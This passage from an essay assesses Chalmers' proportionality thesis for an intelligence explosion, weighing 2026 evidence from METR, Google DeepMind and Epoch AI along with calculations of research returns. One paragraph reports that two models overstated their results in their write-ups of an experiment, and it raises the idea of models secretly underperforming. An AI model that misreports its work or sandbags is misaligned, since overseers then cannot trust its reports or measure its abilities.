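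Chalmers therefore can't use Mill's reading for the proportionality thesis itself. He says increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design, which is a claim about the result after the growing difficulty has had its effect. This makes the thesis easier to refute than a claim about a tendency.

Earman and Roberts also object to Cartwright's view that real situations always contain some influences that no theory covers. If that view is right, they argue, any course of events is compatible with any set of claims about capacities, since someone can always attribute a surprise to such an influence. A defender of AI₇ could also attribute surprises to influences of this kind.

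Hüttemann's reply to the point about dominance is that physicists have laws for combining dispositions, as with the carbon monoxide molecule. He admits that chemistry and biology probably have no such strict laws, though rougher local rules might be enough. Nobody has a rule for combining the effects of better designers, scarcer ideas and fewer chips.

Hüttemann's account of testing is more useful here. According to Newton's first law, a body moves in a straight line at constant speed unless forces act on it. Hüttemann compares this with an invented law that every body rotates unless forces act on it. Nobody can remove every force, but physicists can still test both laws by weakening the magnetic field around a charged object bit by bit. As they do, the object's path gets closer to a straight line, and the object gets no closer to rotating.

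People could vary a suspected defeater in the same way. Suppose three laboratories get 10%, 50% and 100% of the chips they ask for. If their machines improve by 2%, 6% and 10% per generation, respectively, the shortage is probably slowing the first two. If all three improve by 2%, a defender of the argument can't blame the slow progress on the shortage.

### Evidence from AI laboratories in 2026

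AI companies began to publish relevant measurements in 2026. The most detailed come from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

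Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR tracked Anthropic's models using the company's version of an index that combines the results of many tests. METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

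METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, if the pace had doubled with AI, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

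These results support the idea that better models help people build better models, but they can't yet show whether the gains will stay proportionate. In the table above, both lines of machines start with the same 10% gain and separate only when the first generation builds its successor. A single estimate of the speed-up corresponds to the first row, so it can't distinguish between the two lines. To test the thesis, METR would need several estimates, made as the models became more capable, with ranges narrower than 1.1 to 2.9.

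Outsiders also can't check the estimate fully. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. If companies keep such data secret, people may later have trouble telling whether a machine had a capacity, even if someone measured it at the time.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that resembles a test of the thesis. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from extra computing power. Like a good list of defeaters, the policy states an amount and excludes a rival explanation in advance.

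Even so, people disagreed about when Anthropic had crossed its thresholds. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought the company had already reached the one for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an earlier warning threshold. The wording "observe or expect" leaves room for such disputes because an expectation can turn out to be wrong.

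Cotra also writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This condition is close to the proportionality thesis, because the acceleration compounds only if faster research produces models that speed up research even more.

According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported a different result in October. It found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

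About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, which may explain why the speed-up was so small. If all changes take equal effort and AI makes the other 12% instant, but people do the rest as slowly as before, the work goes only about 1.14 times as fast. A defender of the argument could say that human involvement was hiding what the models could do. That may be right, but defenders need to limit this explanation in advance, for example by predicting how fast progress will be once people steer only half of the changes.

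Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind soon gave a more positive account. In an interview that The News International reported in November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Progress may have changed within those weeks, or the two statements may reflect different standards. An interview remark is weaker evidence than an index, so the steady trend should count for more until the company publishes newer figures.

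The research group Epoch AI tested the models' abilities more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

An experiment like this leaves fewer ways to explain away a failure. There was no war or ban, and the models had a budget and instructions to do the task, so the most likely explanation is that they weren't able to do it. A defender could still suggest that the models were secretly reluctant, but both overstated their results in their write-ups, which looks more like trying to succeed than refusing to try. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results don't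 show how much better they had become at inventing one.

### What would count against the thesis

Repeating Epoch AI's experiment with successive models would test the proportionality thesis quite well. Researchers could give each model the same budget and time, and ask it to train the best small model it could. They would need a new task each time, so that no model had already learned the answer. If each 10% gain in the capability of the larger models kept producing small models that were 10% better, the results would support the thesis. If the improvement in the small models fell from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the results would count against it. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with ten times the budget to find out whether a shortage of resources had caused the decline.

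Critics have given reasons to expect such a decline. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the claim that artificial agents will recursively improve themselves, so that their general intelligence grows at an accelerating rate and produces a discontinuity in human history. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

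That figure is less damaging to the thesis than it sounds. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings in transistors. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the results of research increase research effort by enough.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought use a number called r for this comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the supply of chips stays fixed, and software twice as good does research twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year, the time each later doubling takes depends on r as follows.

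| r | Second doubling | Seven doublings (128-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | About 3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 127 years |

If "decades" means 50 years and a hundredfold gain is enough for AI++, the third premise fails when r is below about 0.6. Progress never stops, but it becomes too slow to reach AI++ in time, even without any war, ban or reluctance. Researchers could estimate r long before 2410 from records of how much effort each improvement took.

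The calculation assumes that doubling software quality also doubles intelligence. Thorstad doubts this kind of assumption, because intelligence may grow much more slowly than the quantities that produce it. If each doubling of software quality raised intelligence by only 10%, a hundredfold gain in intelligence would take 49 doublings instead of seven. With r at 1, those doublings would take 49 years, just inside the limit. With r at 0.9, each doubling would take longer than the one before, and the limit would pass long before the 49th. An estimate of r above 0.6 therefore does not support the premise unless researchers also measure how software quality relates to intelligence.
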